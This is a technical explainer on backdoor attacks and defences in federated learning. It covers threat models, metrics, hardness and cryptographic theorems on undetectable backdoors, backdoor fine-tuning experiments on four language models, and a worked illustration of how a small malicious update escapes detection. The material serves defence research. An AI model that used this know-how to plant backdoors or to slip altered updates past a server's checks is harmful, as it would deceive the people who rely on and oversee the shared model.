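# Finding the parameters that carry a backdoor in federated learning, and defending at the level of parameters

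## Federated learning, backdoors and the two problems for a defender

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phone users or hospitals. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which coordinates the work. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, where private photographs and typed messages could improve a model without leaving the device.

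The arrangement keeps the data private, but the server cannot check how a client produced its change. A dishonest client can therefore plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only on inputs with a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger.

### One training round

The server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current model parameters, $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and runs gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that lower the model's error, on its own data. It ends with slightly different parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$, and returns them. The server then averages what it has received. In the original algorithm, FederatedAveraging or FedAvg, a client that holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples gets the weight $n_k/n$:

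$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

The result goes out to a new subset of clients, and the next round begins.

Security researchers usually write the same step in terms of updates. An update is the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, a list with one number for every parameter. With $m$ clients in the round and equal weights, the new model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_k \Delta_k$$

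*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of federated attacks and defences, weights clients equally because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset. Even with equal weights, plain averaging does not filter what clients send, so in a round with ten clients, a tenth of any one client's update goes into the shared model.

Averaging works only because the clients start from the same parameter values. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged each pair. The average was far worse than either network when the two had started from different random values, but it had a lower error on the full training set than either when they had started from the same ones. A parameter with a given index therefore plays a roughly comparable role in every client's copy, so it makes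 sense to compare updates parameter by parameter.

### Parameters, neurons and layers

A parameter, or weight, is one adjustable number. A neuron combines its inputs in a weighted sum and passes the result through a fixed function. In image networks, the corresponding unit is a filter, a small block of weights that slides across the picture and detects one pattern. A layer is a set of neurons or filters that take the previous layer's output as their input.

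Most experiments on federated backdoors use ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning* (2021) reports that this version has 11,173,962 learnable parameters. They form about 4,800 filters, which range from 27 weights each in the first layer to 4,608 each in the last ones. The last four convolutional layers hold nearly three quarters of all the parameters. A defender can look for a backdoor among the 18 layers, the few thousand filters or the eleven million weights.

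Models with ResNet-18 in their names can differ in size. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) reports trials on a "Tiny ResNet-18" with about 0.27 million parameters, roughly a fortieth of the standard model.

### What the attacker controls and what the server sees

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an attacker who wants the shared model to label every car with a racing stripe as a bird. A malicious client trains its copy to make that one mistake and get everything else right, and the averaging carries the mistake into the shared model. The model still labels plain cars correctly, so a user who tests it on ordinary pictures notices nothing. The US standards institute NIST (2025) contrasts this with attacks that severely reduce a model's overall accuracy, which routine performance checks usually expose.

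*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a backdoor semantic if its trigger is a natural feature of the scene, such as a racing stripe, and artificial if its trigger is a mark the attacker adds, such as a white square in the corner of the image.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also set out a threat model that much later work has kept. The attacker fully controls one or a few clients, including their data, training procedure and the updates they send. The attacker can change tactics from round to round, but cannot control the server's averaging rule or the honest clients. In the team's 2018 experiments, a single malicious client in a single round could bring an undefended model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. Dao and colleagues got 99.4% in 2025 with a one-round attack that also amplified the malicious updates. Success averaged 58.2% when malicious clients sent unamplified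 updates with a fixed trigger and took part only when randomly selected.

The papers' other assumptions differ, which affects how much weight each result deserves. Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker controls 10 of 100 clients and doesn't know the server's defence. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a defence of the same name, places exactly four malicious clients among the 20 clients in every round. Fenaux and colleagues allow up to eight in 20, and their attacker knows the defence, its settings and every honest update before sending anything.

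The server has much less information. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of attacks by several clients at once, notes that in federated learning "the aggregator sees only these updates". The server does not have the clients' pictures or labels, and it is not told the trigger or the attacker's target class. Wan and colleagues and Dao and colleagues also assume that it has no clean data of its own. Fenaux and colleagues give it a small clean set, typically 2,000 images or 4% of the training data, which allows defences that retrain the model a little after averaging.

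Some systems further restrict what the server can see by using secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this also protects the attacker, since nobody can inspect a suspicious update or trace it to its sender. Defences that compare clients need either access to individual updates or extra cryptography to compare them without revealing them.

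### Why honest updates differ

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every sample is drawn independently from the same distribution. Client data rarely are. If one person photographs dogs and another photographs lorries, a model that suits the first may do badly for the second. McMahan and colleagues note that the error on one client's data can be an arbitrarily bad estimate of the error on all clients' data. As a result, even honest clients' updates push the shared model in different directions.

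Experimenters simulate such non-IID data by using a Dirichlet distribution to split each class of a public dataset into random, unequal shares among the clients. One setting, often written $\alpha$, controls the skew. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) explains that a larger $\alpha$ brings the clients' data closer to IID. Wan and colleagues use 0.9, while Dao and colleagues use 0.5 and found values as low as 0.2 in earlier work. Two results on "non-IID CIFAR-10" can therefore come from problems of quite different difficulty.

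Wan and colleagues measured how much the updates of honest clients can differ in direction. They compared the updates of 20 clients, four of which ran a sophisticated attack called 3DFed, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for two at a right angle and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. One pair of honest clients scored 0.77 and another −0.54. The backdoored updates scored about −0.08 against honest ones, well inside that range. An update that points in an unusual direction may therefore come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual photographs.

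### The measures

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Lian and colleagues count only inputs that do not already belong to the target class. If $f$ is the model, $x \oplus g$ an input $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ its true class and $y^*$ the target class, then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(x \oplus g) = y^* \mid y \neq y^*\right]$$

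Excluding pictures from the target class matters when comparing papers. Wan and colleagues still report a success rate near 10% on CIFAR-10 and near 1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, after MARS has caught every malicious client. A clean model would score about the same if the count included pictures from the target class, so their 10% probably means that no backdoor is left. Dao and colleagues report rates as low as 0.0% on CIFAR-10.

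The attack's success rate also changes from round to round, so an average or a peak can mislead on its own. Dao and colleagues report both the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack and the highest value in any round. Against a defence called Robust Learning Rate, a fixed-trigger attack on CIFAR-10 had an average success rate of 11.3% and a peak of 100%.

Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Dao and colleagues measure a defence's effect on it in training runs without any attack, which isolates the accuracy that honest users lose because of the defence.

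Two further measures apply to defences that flag clients as malicious. The true-positive rate is the share of malicious clients flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest clients flagged. FLAME, a defence that discards updates with unusual directions, shows why both are necessary. In one of the CIFAR-10 tests by Wan and colleagues, it flagged all the attackers, but its false-positive rate was 31.25%, so it discarded the updates of five of the 16 honest clients in each round.

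A false-positive rate also looks milder than it is when attackers are rare. The experiments of Dao and colleagues average about one malicious client and nine honest ones per round. At that ratio, a defence that flags every attacker and 30% of honest clients would flag nearly three honest clients for each attacker. Dao and colleagues therefore report precision, the share of flagged clients that are malicious, for rounds with attackers, and the false-positive rate only for rounds without any. Their false-positive rates are not directly comparable with those of Wan and colleagues, who put attackers in every round of their main tests.

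### The two problems

The defender does not know which weights carry the backdoor. With the trigger, the defender could run images through the model with and without it and note which neurons react. Wan and colleagues start with this measure but abandon it because a real server has neither the trigger nor the clients' images. The server has only millions of numbers per client, and unusual values are common among them for reasons unrelated to an attack.

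The second problem is that a remedy applied equally to all weights also changes the useful ones. An update is the sum $\Delta = h + b$, where $h$ is what the client's ordinary training contributes and $b$ is the change that produces the backdoor. A server that halves the update keeps $h/2 + b/2$, which shrinks the useful learning in the same proportion as the backdoor. Whole-update clipping has the same effect because it multiplies every coordinate of an update whose norm is too large by one factor. NIST judges that clipping gives some protection but usually lowers accuracy and does not fully solve the problem.

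Uniform remedies are attractive because a defender can use them without knowing where the backdoor is. A defender who could find the backdoor would be able to shrink $b$ and leave $h$ alone, but only if the two are in different places, and they may not be. *SoK* (2023), an evaluation of backdoor triggers in image classifiers, explains the intuition behind removing neurons by dividing them into three groups: those that serve the main task, those that serve the backdoor, and those that serve both. The larger the shared group, the less a precise remedy can gain over a uniform one.

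### Detecting, reconstructing, locating, removing

The word "detection" covers a good deal in this literature, and it helps to keep four tasks apart.

- Detecting a backdoor means deciding whether a model contains one. The answer is yes or no.
- Reconstructing the trigger means working backwards from the model to an input pattern that sets the backdoor off.
- Locating the backdoor means finding parameters whose restoration to honest values removes it. More than one set of parameters may qualify.
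- Removing it means changing the model so that the trigger stops working and ordinary accuracy survives.

Standard classifications do not list the third task separately. For finished models, *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) lists detection, prediction of the target class, and removal. NIST treats trigger reconstruction as one class of defence and groups model inspection and repair in another.

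Solving one task does not solve the next. A defender can remove a backdoor without knowing that it exists, and *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) calls Fine-Pruning, an early method that deletes neurons and then retrains, "blind" for this reason. A defender can also remove a backdoor without locating it, since retraining the whole model on clean examples sometimes works. Reconstructing one trigger may not be enough, because a model may respond to several. Lian and colleagues trained models in which each malicious client used only one piece of a trigger. In these models, the most effective piece alone achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models whose attackers had all used the whole trigger.

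The broadest practical comparison comes from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that set teams to work on collections of clean and backdoored models. The models were already trained, so there were no clients or updates to compare. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models, when the analyst had reference models for comparison. In large, complex networks, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Trigger reconstruction held up better as models grew, but it required much more computation. Removing a backdoor without harming normal performance remained an unsolved problem, and even after a repair, defenders could not be certain that the model was clean. Theorems also limit what a detector can achieve in general.

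### Scoring and editing

Defences that look inside an update either score the client or edit the update. Scoring defences use information about weights, neurons or layers to decide whether to accept or reject the client's whole contribution. Editing defences change only the suspect parameters and keep the rest.

MARS is a scoring defence that uses only the weights to compute, for each neuron, a bound on how strongly the output can react to a change in the input. It keeps the highest 5% of these values in each layer and sorts the clients into two groups according to how the values are distributed. If the groups differ enough, it discards the one with the larger values. Wan and colleagues compare distributions because the highest values may occur in different neurons in different malicious clients. The method can therefore identify an attacker without finding which neurons carry the backdoor.

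Editing the model depends far more than scoring clients on finding the right weights. If the defender edits the wrong ones, the backdoor stays and the model loses something useful, whereas a wrong score loses one client's contribution for one round. True-positive and false-positive rates therefore describe a scoring defence well, but an editing defence has to be judged by attack success rate and main-task accuracy.

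Editing has the practical advantage that it remains possible under secure aggregation, where the server cannot see individual updates to score them. The server can edit the shared model after averaging, instead of editing each update beforehand.

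## Theorems on whether a backdoor can be found

A server that has all of a model's weights has, in principle, the information it needs to find a backdoor. The theorems in this section address whether a program could do so in a reasonable time, and the answers differ for detecting a backdoor, reconstructing its trigger, locating its weights and removing it. Nearly all the theorems concern one finished model rather than a round of client updates, so their assumptions matter as much as their conclusions.

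### Comparing a network with a known function

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) proves two propositions about detecting backdoors in ReLU networks, whose neurons output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Both assume the defender has a reference function $g$ that returns the correct output for every input. In this setting, a network $f$ has a backdoor if $f(x) \neq g(x)$ for at least one input $x$ in $[0,1]^n$, the set of all lists of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1.

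Deciding whether such an input exists is NP-hard (Proposition 1). Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, because it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three conditions with "or", such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Wang and colleagues translate any such formula into a network that gives a positive output for some input exactly when the formula has a solution.

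Each variable becomes an input $x_k$, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Two neurons compute

$$\hat{x}_k = \max(2x_k - 1,\, 0), \qquad \bar{x}_k = \max(1 - 2x_k,\, 0)$$

so $\hat{x}_k$ is 1 when the variable is true and $\bar{x}_k$ is 1 when it is false. For clause $i$, the network adds the three matching values and caps the sum at 1, which gives $f_i(x)$. With $m$ clauses, the output is

$$f(x) = \max\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x) - m + 1,\; 0\right)$$

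The reference network $g$ has the same shape but all its weights are zero, so it always outputs zero.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, every $f_i$ equals 1 and $f$ outputs 1, which differs from $g$. Conversely, suppose $f$ is positive at some input, possibly with fractional values. Rounding each value to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, never lowers $f$. Every quantity is then a whole number, so the output is at least 1, which requires all $m$ clauses to hold. The rounded input therefore satisfies the formula. This means that a fast backdoor checker would also be a fast 3-SAT solver.

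NP-hardness describes the worst case. Unless P = NP, no fast program is right about every possible network, but one could still be right about every network that real clients produce. Hiding a hard formula in a model isn't enough to make a backdoor undetectable. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that, for any particular solvable formula, a trivial program with the solution written into it recognises the backdoor at once. Undetectability requires randomly generated backdoors that defeat every efficient program, and nobody has shown that 3-SAT is hard in this average-case sense.

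The proposition also relies on a reference function $g$, which a federated server doesn't have. If the server had $g$, it could use it directly instead of training a model. The proposition also counts any disagreement with $g$ as a backdoor, so it doesn't separate planted behaviour from ordinary mistakes.

### Searching for very rare inputs

Proposition 2 concerns gradient-based search, which starts from an input and follows the slope of the network's output towards inputs where the network behaves differently. Wang and colleagues describe two networks that agree on all but a tiny share of inputs. Outside that region, their outputs and slopes are identical, so the slopes cannot guide a search from there into the region.

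Their example is a single neuron that averages its $n$ inputs and fires only when the average passes a threshold. If the inputs are uniformly random, the average of many of them stays close to 1/2 and almost never reaches a high threshold. The published proof contains a slip here: it sets the threshold at 1/2, which random inputs exceed half the time. A threshold of 3/4 repairs it, because Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, then gives

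$$\Pr\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k \geq \frac{3}{4}\right] \leq e^{-n/8}$$

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, for which the bound is below $10^{-166}$.

The proposition applies to detection and trigger reconstruction only where the defender searches over inputs. A defender who read this neuron's weights and threshold would see immediately what makes it fire. Gradient search can still work on ordinary models, as it did for many teams in the TrojAI programme, because photographs are far from uniformly random and trained classifiers are rarely flat outside a small region. Wang and colleagues took the proposition as a reason to study "edge-case" backdoors, which target real but unusual inputs, such as photographs of one airline's planes.

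### The same behaviour in different layers

Another theorem in *Attack of the Tails* bears on location, though Wang and colleagues use it for a different argument. It starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs with a tiny alteration that makes a model err. Suppose that alterations of size at most $\varepsilon$ fool a network on $N$ chosen inputs. Under a condition on layer $l$, there is then a change to that layer's weights alone that makes the network err on the same inputs without any alteration and leaves its output on the other given examples as it was. The size of the change satisfies

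$$\lVert W_l - W_l' \rVert \leq \frac{\varepsilon \sqrt{N}}{\rho_l}$$

where $\rho_l$, the smallest singular value of the layer's activations, measures how distinctly the layer represents the examples.

Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, a major open problem. Their theorem holds for any layer that meets its condition, which matters more to a defender trying to find the weights. If several layers meet the condition, a change in any one of them can produce the same behaviour on the given examples, so the defender cannot tell from that behaviour alone which layer was changed. However, the condition is hard to meet because the layer must have at least as many inputs as there are examples, and training sets often contain tens of thousands of examples.

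### Cryptographic undetectability

Cryptography provides the average-case hardness that 3-SAT lacks. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's decision on any application by altering the application slightly. The bank wants to know whether it has received an honest model $h$ or a backdoored model $\tilde{h}$.

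The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient randomised program $A$ that examines a model and answers 0 or 1,

$$\left|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1]\right| \leq \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the level of security, much as key length does in encryption, and $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $\lambda$. Under black-box undetectability, $A$ can submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box undetectability is a much stronger guarantee because $A$ also receives the architecture and every weight.

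The black-box theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in the output of any training procedure. Without the key, no efficient program can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even if it reads the backdoored model's weights. Having a collection of triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one, which Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

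The construction is not designed to hide this mechanism from someone who inspects the weights, so an inspector might well notice the backdoor and still be unable to produce a working trigger. The theorem rules out detecting the backdoor from outputs alone and reconstructing the trigger, but not detecting the backdoor from the weights.

The white-box theorems rule out detection from weights, but only for two kinds of network with one hidden layer. In both, the hidden weights are random and training changes only the output layer. One kind uses cosine neurons, and its proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, an assumption that also underlies much post-quantum encryption. The other uses ReLU neurons, and its proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which means finding a pattern in only a few coordinates of high-dimensional noise. Under these assumptions, no efficient program can tell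 a backdoored network from a clean one, even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training.

White-box undetectability also limits how well a backdoor can be located. If a program listed suspicious weights, its lists for backdoored and clean models would have to look alike, since any difference would reveal the backdoor. A list could still be correct, as a list of all the weights always is, but the program could not confirm that restoring those weights had removed a backdoor.

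In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to networks produced by any training method, provided that the developer obfuscates the network before releasing it. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs have the same size and behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a rewritten version came from. The theorem assumes that such obfuscation and one-way functions exist. The backdoors are also non-replicable, meaning that seeing a triggered input does not let someone make others, as it did with the white-box backdoors of 2022. Honest models must be obfuscated in the same way, because the theorem compares obfuscated models only with one another.

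These results don't cover ordinary deep networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 white-box proofs depend on weights from a known random distribution, which gives a detector an exact description of a clean model, and that obfuscation remains impractical. A proof for ordinarily trained classifiers would probably need a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has yet, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026). *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors that no program can detect from the weights, however much computing power it has.

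*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, studies the related problem of recognising a triggered input when it arrives. The attacker chooses the backdoored function directly, but the attack has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With limited computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation.

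A federated client has less control than the attackers in these theorems. In the 2022 white-box results, the attacker chooses the random hidden weights, whereas in federated learning the server sets the starting model. Kalavasis and colleagues let the attacker deliver an entire network, but a federated client can only return parameter values for a fixed architecture, and the server averages these with other clients' updates. The server lacks the training data but can compare many updates. The theorems therefore rule out a detector that works for every kind of model, but leave open whether one could detect every malicious update to a ResNet-18.

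### Trigger rules that a model learns from labels

Many federated attackers create a backdoor without cryptography, by relabeling some of their training data and then training as usual. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor made this way cannot have a trigger rule that is easy to install but computationally infeasible to learn from examples.

A trigger rule, which Kaneko calls a verifier, is a function $V$ with $V(x) = 1$ if input $x$ should set off the backdoor and $V(x) = 0$ otherwise. The rule may be as simple as the presence of one word, or it may depend on sentence structure or writing style. If many different triggers satisfy the rule, the attacker can switch to a new one whenever the defender blocks the last, so the defender needs to recover the rule itself.

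Kaneko calls an installation poisoning-based if the rule enters training only through labels. The training procedure receives a set $S$ of inputs $x_i$ with their labels $V(x_i)$. The inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, which is also used to test the backdoor. The attacker may choose that distribution with the rule in mind and may run the training, but the architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on the rule.

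Installation succeeds if the backdoor rarely fails on triggers (error rate $\varepsilon_1$) and rarely fires on other inputs (error rate $\varepsilon_0$). Both rates are needed because a model that misbehaves on every input has a perfect attack success rate without having learned any rule.

The central lemma is that successful installation is itself learning. To classify a new input, one can feed it to the backdoored model and check whether the malicious output appears. Training followed by this check is a procedure that takes labelled examples and returns an approximation $h_S$ of the rule, with

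$$\Pr[h_S(x) \neq V(x)] \leq \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

Poisoning can install the rule only if an efficient algorithm can learn it, because a successful poisoning attack would itself be such an algorithm. If such an algorithm exists, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule, if necessary by running the attacker's training procedure.

A secret key doesn't change this. If the model receives the key as part of its input, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there only through the labels, so the lemma applies. The result doesn't contradict the 2022 backdoors, because their secrets enter through altered random numbers or a direct change to the model.

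### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the dichotomy by fine-tuning four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker trained each model to give a fixed malicious response to triggers. The defender started from the same base model, received the same number of labelled examples, and trained the model to classify whether an input was a trigger.

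The main test applied two secret rules to sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The learnable rule checks whether the number in one secret position is at least 512. The hard rule multiplies the 16 numbers by secret weights, adds the results, and checks whether the remainder after division by 1,024 is at least 512. Kaneko also tested three published attacks, whose triggers are sentence structure (Hidden Killer), writing style (StyleBkd) and statistical word patterns (BITE). The table gives results with 10,000 training triggers, and chance is 50%.

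| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Hidden Killer | 86% | 84% |
| StyleBkd | 79% | 80% |
| BITE | 90% | 88% |

The ranges cover the four models, and the single figures are averages over them. The attacker's accuracy is the average of the share of triggers on which the backdoor fires and the share of other inputs on which it does not. Under the hard rule, Llama-3-8B gave the malicious response to 30% of new triggers and 30% of new non-trigger inputs. The attackers' models scored 82–87% on the hard rule's training examples, so they had memorised those examples without learning the rule. Sixteen positions are too few for cryptographic security, so this comparison shows only that standard fine-tuning fails to learn the rule, and another algorithm might succeed.

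In another test, the trigger was a set of one to ten particular strings that all had to appear in a text. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and recorded how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reduce their error to 5%. For every number of strings, the two medians were either equal or one sample size apart, and the attacker never needed more examples than the defender.

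Kaneko then withheld the true labels. The defender used Piccolo, an existing trigger-reconstruction method, to propose likely triggers, and labelled each input by the backdoored model's response. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than before. With three to eight, it needed about one step more, and with ten, most runs failed to reach the target within 10,000 examples. Finding representative triggers had become the main difficulty. The defender still had some help, because the search used the attacker's fixed response as its goal.

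One important limit of the dichotomy for federated learning is that it concerns reconstructing the trigger rule and does not locate any weights. A defender who can recognise triggers could block those inputs, or run them through the model to see which neurons react, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this will identify a set of weights that can be removed.

The dichotomy also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko expects these to come from adversarial testing or from investigations after an incident, but the server in most federated experiments has no triggered inputs.

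Finally, the definition excludes weights that an attacker writes directly, but a federated client can submit any numbers. A client that relabels its images and otherwise trains as instructed comes close to meeting Kaneko's conditions. Amplifying its update by a fixed factor probably changes little, since the factor carries no information about the trigger. The guarantee no longer applies if a client calculates weights from the rule itself or optimises its training images against a secret key.

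### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

If detection can be impossible, a defender may treat every model as though it were backdoored. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues includes a limited remedy that averages the model's outputs over copies of each input with random noise added. Under smoothness conditions on the data, this neutralises triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change. The paper also shows that further training can fail to remove a backdoor, because any network has an equivalent of similar size, with one extra layer, that gradient descent leaves unchanged. A federated client cannot add a layer to the shared model, so this theorem doesn't settle whether fine-tuning removes backdoors in federated learning.

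In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that, for some kinds of data, a backdoor can be removed completely even if it is undetectable. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, a user can pick a random number $u$, use the program to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then use it again to add the two results. The chance that at least one of these three calls gives a wrong answer is at most 45%. Repeating the calculation with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs are faulty.

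Goldwasser and colleagues require a cleaned machine-learning model to be almost independent of the suspect one. Its distribution must nearly match that of a "canonical" model, which depends only on the true data and the defender's choices, so an attacker gains nothing by secretly picking one accurate model over another. The defender can check the suspect model's accuracy on a modest number of labelled examples, so the only assumption it must make without checking is about the data.

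One method produces an entire clean model. It applies when the inputs are $n$ random values of $\pm 1$ and the labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, such as a shallow decision tree, which is a sum of simple patterns that each have a weight of at least $\tau$. A sufficiently accurate suspect model must contain all these patterns, even if it has a backdoor. The defender queries the model to list the patterns, discards the model's weights for them, and estimates new weights from fresh labelled data. Any sufficiently accurate suspect model leads to the same list, so the new model does not depend on the attacker's choices. For some functions this takes polynomial time, although the corresponding learning problem is conjectured to have no polynomial-time solution.

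A more efficient method corrects one answer at a time, for data whose labels are close to a linear function. The defender queries the model at random points on lines through the input, extrapolates along each line to that input, and takes the median. This needs no labelled data beyond the accuracy check, but it magnifies ordinary errors. Guaranteeing an error of at most $\delta$ requires the suspect model to be accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs, where $n$ is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 input values, so the model's error must be about 61,000 times smaller than the error guaranteed for the corrected answer. For labels close to a polynomial of degree $d$, the factor grows to the order of $(nd^2)^d$.

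Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can work for all data. If the labels have no structure, querying the suspect model gives no advantage over collecting examples and learning from scratch. Their positive results assume uniformly distributed inputs and simple labels, and nobody has shown that photographs come close to meeting either condition. The methods address only the removal of a backdoor. They use the suspect model's outputs without examining its weights, and they replace the model or its answers instead of repairing individual parameters.

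## How a small malicious change hides among millions of parameters

The theorems don't settle whether a server could recognise every malicious update to an ordinary network such as ResNet-18. There the difficulty is statistical, because a few thousand altered parameters sit among eleven million that vary anyway. The number of parameters makes the altered ones hard to find, but the attacker stays hidden because honest clients also differ from one another.

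### Eleven million parameters, eleven thousand altered

As an illustration, suppose a model has 11 million parameters, about as many as ResNet-18. An honest update changes each one by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. A malicious client trains in the same way, then adds $3s$ to 11,000 of the parameters, or one in a thousand.

The length of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. For an honest client this is about $\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}\,s$, or $3{,}317s$. The malicious shift adds $9s^2$ on each of 11,000 coordinates, or $99{,}000s^2$ in all, so the length grows by a factor of

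$$\sqrt{\frac{11{,}000{,}000 + 99{,}000}{11{,}000{,}000}} \approx 1.0045$$

The malicious update is about 0.45% longer than an honest one, and the shift changes its direction by about five degrees.

Looking at single coordinates works no better. A server could flag every coordinate that has moved by more than $3s$. Random noise pushes about half of the shifted coordinates above that line and half below it, so the server catches about 5,500 of them. It also flags 0.27% of the innocent coordinates, which is about 29,700. More than five in six of the flagged coordinates are therefore innocent. Other thresholds exchange one kind of error for the other:

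| Threshold | Malicious coordinates flagged | Innocent coordinates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| $2s$ | 9,300 | 500,000 |
| $3s$ | 5,500 | 29,700 |
| $4s$ | 1,700 | 700 |
| $5s$ | 250 | 6 |

At $5s$ nearly every flag is correct, but the server misses 98% of the malicious coordinates.

The change would still be easy to detect if a defender knew which 11,000 coordinates carry the backdoor. Adding up those coordinates would cancel most of the noise but preserve the shift, so the attacker's total would lie about 315 standard deviations from an honest client's.

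### Why honest clients hide the attacker

If honest noise were independent across coordinates and had the same spread for every client, the server could catch this attacker easily. An honest update's squared length would be a sum of 11 million independent terms, whose fluctuations would almost cancel. Honest lengths would then vary by only about 0.02%, so the attacker's excess of 0.45% would be 21 standard deviations. The server could also detect the attacker by counting coordinates beyond $3s$, since the malicious update would have about 35,200 and an honest one about 29,700, give or take 170. It would then know which client was malicious, but still not which coordinates carried the shift.

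The spread of changes varies among real clients because they hold different pictures and different amounts of data. If one honest client's changes are all 1% larger than usual, its update is 1% longer, which is more than twice the attacker's excess length. If they are 2% larger, about 36,000 of its coordinates pass the $3s$ line, more than in the attacker's update.

In the 20-client round described earlier, Wan and colleagues also found that the 3DFed attackers' updates can be even shorter than honest ones. 3DFed and two similar attacks look for a backdoored model close to the current shared one, so they don't need to amplify their updates, and a limit on length leaves such updates unchanged.

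Honest updates in the same round were far from independent noise. Two independent random updates in 11 million dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.0003 in magnitude, but each of the 16 honest clients had one of at least 0.35 in magnitude with some other honest client. Honest updates therefore share a limited number of strong directions, which probably reflect the image classes in the clients' data.

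The cosine similarity between an attacker's update and an honest client's was typically about −0.08 and ranged from −0.19 to 0.10. Between attackers, it ranged from −0.10 to −0.04. A defence that flags the most similar updates would therefore have flagged the honest pair at 0.77, and one that flags the most dissimilar updates would have flagged the honest pair at −0.54.

The full table of cosines reveals more about the attackers than any single pair does. Each of the four attackers had cosines no larger than 0.19 in absolute value with every other client, while every honest client had at least one larger cosine. A defender who noticed this could have separated the attackers in that round. The pattern may come from the noise that 3DFed adds to make its updates less alike. One round of one attack is also too little evidence to base a detection rule on.

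*A Little Is Enough* (2019) computed a range within which an attacker could change parameters without detection, even when all clients drew their data from the same distribution.

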